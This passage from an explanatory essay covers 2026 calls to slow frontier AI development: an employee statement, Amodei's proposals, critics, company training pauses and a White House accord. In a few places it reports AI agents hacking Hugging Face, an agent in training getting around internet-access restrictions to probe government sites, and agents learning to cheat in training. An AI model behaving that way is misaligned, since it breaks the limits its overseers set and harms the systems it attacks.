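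Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter, but its list of dangers began with the entrenchment of existing inequalities and ended with human extinction. Gebru's dispute with Google had also been about whether a company could silence its own researchers. The letter probably influenced the law somewhat, since both of Wiener's bills protected whistleblowers and SB 53 made that protection binding in California. OpenAI changed its policy before the letter came out, so the credit for that change belongs to journalists and the people who had refused to sign the company's exit agreements.

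### Employees and executives ask for a slower pace

In July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing such research, and argued that no company or country could risk slowing down alone.

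One copy of the statement has 1,171 signatures. The signatories include Amodei and Leike, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Encode AI, one of the groups that helped organise the statement, had sponsored SB 1047 when the group went by another name.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories asked only for a means of slowing down if they needed one, not for anyone to stop or pause. They also disagreed among themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panic. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that the new tools would not sprawl. The signatures show that concern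 inside the companies goes well beyond a few people who resigned, but not how many colleagues read the statement and declined to sign.

The executives responded quickly. Hadas Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement. On 28 July Altman said in an interview that companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden around these new capability levels".

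Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. Texas Public Radio reported that Coxon's claims had prompted Amodei and other executives to speak. His claims may have affected the timing, but Amodei had signed the employees' statement weeks earlier, and Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks.

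Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons of his own. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in the Hugging Face attack he saw a warning that a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with nearly the access of an employee, as supervisors do in some banks. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises.
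2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law may forbid parts of this, so they would need help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking whether anyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. He thought companies could begin without waiting for new laws or an exemption from competition rules.

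Amodei still thinks the pause idea of 2023 "made little sense back then". The models of the time could not act or deceive well enough to teach researchers much about alignment, so he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He has a point about laboratory research, but the pause letter also called for shared rules, outside auditors and new regulators, and nobody needed a more capable model to start on those. Three and a half years later, Amodei was asking for some of these measures himself.

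### Opponents and critics

Jensen Huang of Nvidia became one of the industry's most prominent opponents of a slowdown. Slower AI development would reduce demand for his company's chips, although that doesn't make him wrong. Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that AI companies didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had held back a model on its own, according to ETV Bharat's "Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns" (September 2026). Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the employees' statement, so the company's leaders did not all agree.

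Trump rejected the idea as well. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China. Amodei's third step needs the cooperation of both governments, so their reactions were a serious setback.

Other critics wanted more than Amodei had offered. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, called for a ban on AI that improves itself and for criminal penalties when AI systems break the law. His colleague Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents, "now and in the future", whereas in 2023 few people doubted that a company could switch off its own chatbot.

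In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that the race was dangerous but objected to letting Amodei decide how to run it. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules that the leading company helps write may be good, but competitors and the public have reason to check them. According to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express, Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors but warned against leaving control to "a handful of entities". LeCun had worried about the same thing in 2023.

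### Training pauses

Companies slowed down several times in 2026, though never together. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for about two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for longer. In late September it announced a wider pause after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported in "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites..." (September 2026) that the company would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI's latest model by early December was GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pauses did not keep it from releasing new models for long.

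Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model, though no accident had prompted the delay. Amodei announced on 30 November that the training would move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the model's abilities to working on security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research runs continued, which would recover some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

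Anthropic's pause is the clearest case of a company acting on the safety community's argument, because Anthropic gave up time in a race it was leading. The sacrifice was modest, since the pause was much shorter than the six months the pause letter had requested and the company announced it 11 days after raising $81.3 billion in a record sale of shares. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, so they are better evidence that accidents can change a company's plans than that arguments can.

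Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way for companies to agree on slower progress. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, he wants them to measure how well a model predicts the next piece of a text and to agree on a score that nobody will beat until safety monitoring catches up. The measure, perplexity, is lower for better models. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect model would score 1.

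OpenAI gave perplexity scores of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and under 0.8 for its latest models. Perplexity as usually defined cannot fall below 1, so these scores must use a different scale. Rivals would have to agree on the scale and the test text before they could agree on a limit, and outsiders would have to check the results. Pachocki concedes that methods which improve a model's reasoning can make it more capable without changing its score. A limit on the score would also do little about the cheating that OpenAI's agents had learned in later training.

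### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangers involving cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and to make sure the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and then an outside auditor or evaluator would check that these controls worked, and a committee of each company's board would oversee the process.

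The accord is not a law, and it lets each company choose its own auditor and testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, contrasts the accord with a June order that set up voluntary government checks of frontier models before release. The firm thought the White House had since moved towards letting companies police themselves. Trump also told government departments to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed.

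Amodei had called for outside evaluators 17 days before the accord. The similarity may reflect his influence, since he signed it, but the point of his essay was to limit the pace of progress, and the accord does not do that. The promise about hacking seems to respond directly to the summer's incidents. Zuckerberg, who opposed a general slowdown, praised the accord as a "significant positive step". Both men could support it because it asked companies to check their models more carefully without asking them to slow down.

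On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities after 120 days, around the start of February 2027. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the force's members met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they aim to have held their first board committee reviews. These promises are specific enough for outsiders to see whether the companies keep them, but nobody can fine a company that misses a date.

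Amodei now wants Congress to make such checks compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law requiring risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators inside companies. The law would also set speed limits on AI that improves itself and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. A regulator could block the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Amodei called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

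Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's list but doubts that it would be hard for companies to game. He argues that the evaluators have not received the full access Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because both companies want to protect trade secrets. Amodei says the evaluators have begun work. Their ability to reject a company's explanation and tell the public why will matter more than their presence in its office.

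### Who called for restraint in 2023 and in 2026

In spring 2023 most people who asked for a pause worked outside the companies that would have had to stop, and Altman criticised the pause letter. In 2026 he and Amodei asked for slower progress, as did many of their senior researchers. These requests were weaker than the 2023 letter, which had asked every laboratory to stop immediately for six months. The employees in 2026 wanted the ability to slow down later.

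In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, demanded strict control of AI companies at the same conference in Washington. Sanders wanted an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence, while Bannon wanted slower development and a national regulator. Texas Public Radio linked Bannon's part of the movement to concerns about jobs, child safety and the power of technology companies, so some of the pressure for a slowdown came from people worried about present harms.

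Gebru was unimpressed by the executives' new warnings. When Duran (2026) asked her about them in November, in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she called them "the same old, same old, basically, with more money". In her view, people who say AI may bring either utopia or the apocalypse mean that they should be the ones to control it. She recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change, and he answered that AI could kill every human while climate change would not.

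She also linked the warnings to defence contracts and to the companies' plans to sell shares, and said the companies were now using the danger as an excuse not to sell. Anthropic sold its shares two weeks later, so she was wrong about that company. Her account also fits billionaires better than the thousand or so employees, many of whom asked for outside control of their employers. Her objection to who gets to decide is stronger, because executives wrote the main proposals of autumn 2026 and six companies negotiated the accord. The people who label data or live beside data centres had no comparable role.

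The table shows how much each of the main measures and proposals offers on present harms and on catastrophic risks.

| Measure | Present harms | Catastrophic risks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Mentions bias and privacy | Warns of catastrophe; led to a scientific report and testing institutes | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Bans some uses; sets duties for high-risk ones such as hiring | Testing and incident reports for the most powerful models | Law; most high-risk duties postponed |
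| California's SB 53, 2025 | Little | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Law |
| White House accord, 2026 | None | Controls and audits for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended hacking | Voluntary |
| Amodei's five principles, 2026 | Would leave liability and most state laws in place | Audits, evaluators and speed limits | Proposal |

Of the disputed risks, discrimination has lost the most attention. It was prominent in Biden's order and in the first draft of the AI Act, but Britain's institute has dropped it, Europe has postponed the rules on hiring software, and the accord does not mention it. Most American rules on present harms come from the states, and TVW notes that Trump has signed orders to limit state regulation of AI. Amodei opposes a federal law that would override the states in most areas. He also thinks a company that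 obeys AI regulations should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. These two positions would help someone like Megan Garcia, whose case depended on ordinary law on defective products.

Lawmakers have acted on other present harms. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. That October Newsom signed a law that Garcia had campaigned for, which requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and regularly remind children that they are not talking to a person. Both laws protect victims with whom almost every voter sympathizes, and lawmakers could pass them without settling whether AI could escape human control. People rejected by a hiring program are harder to identify, and may never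 find out that software made the decision.
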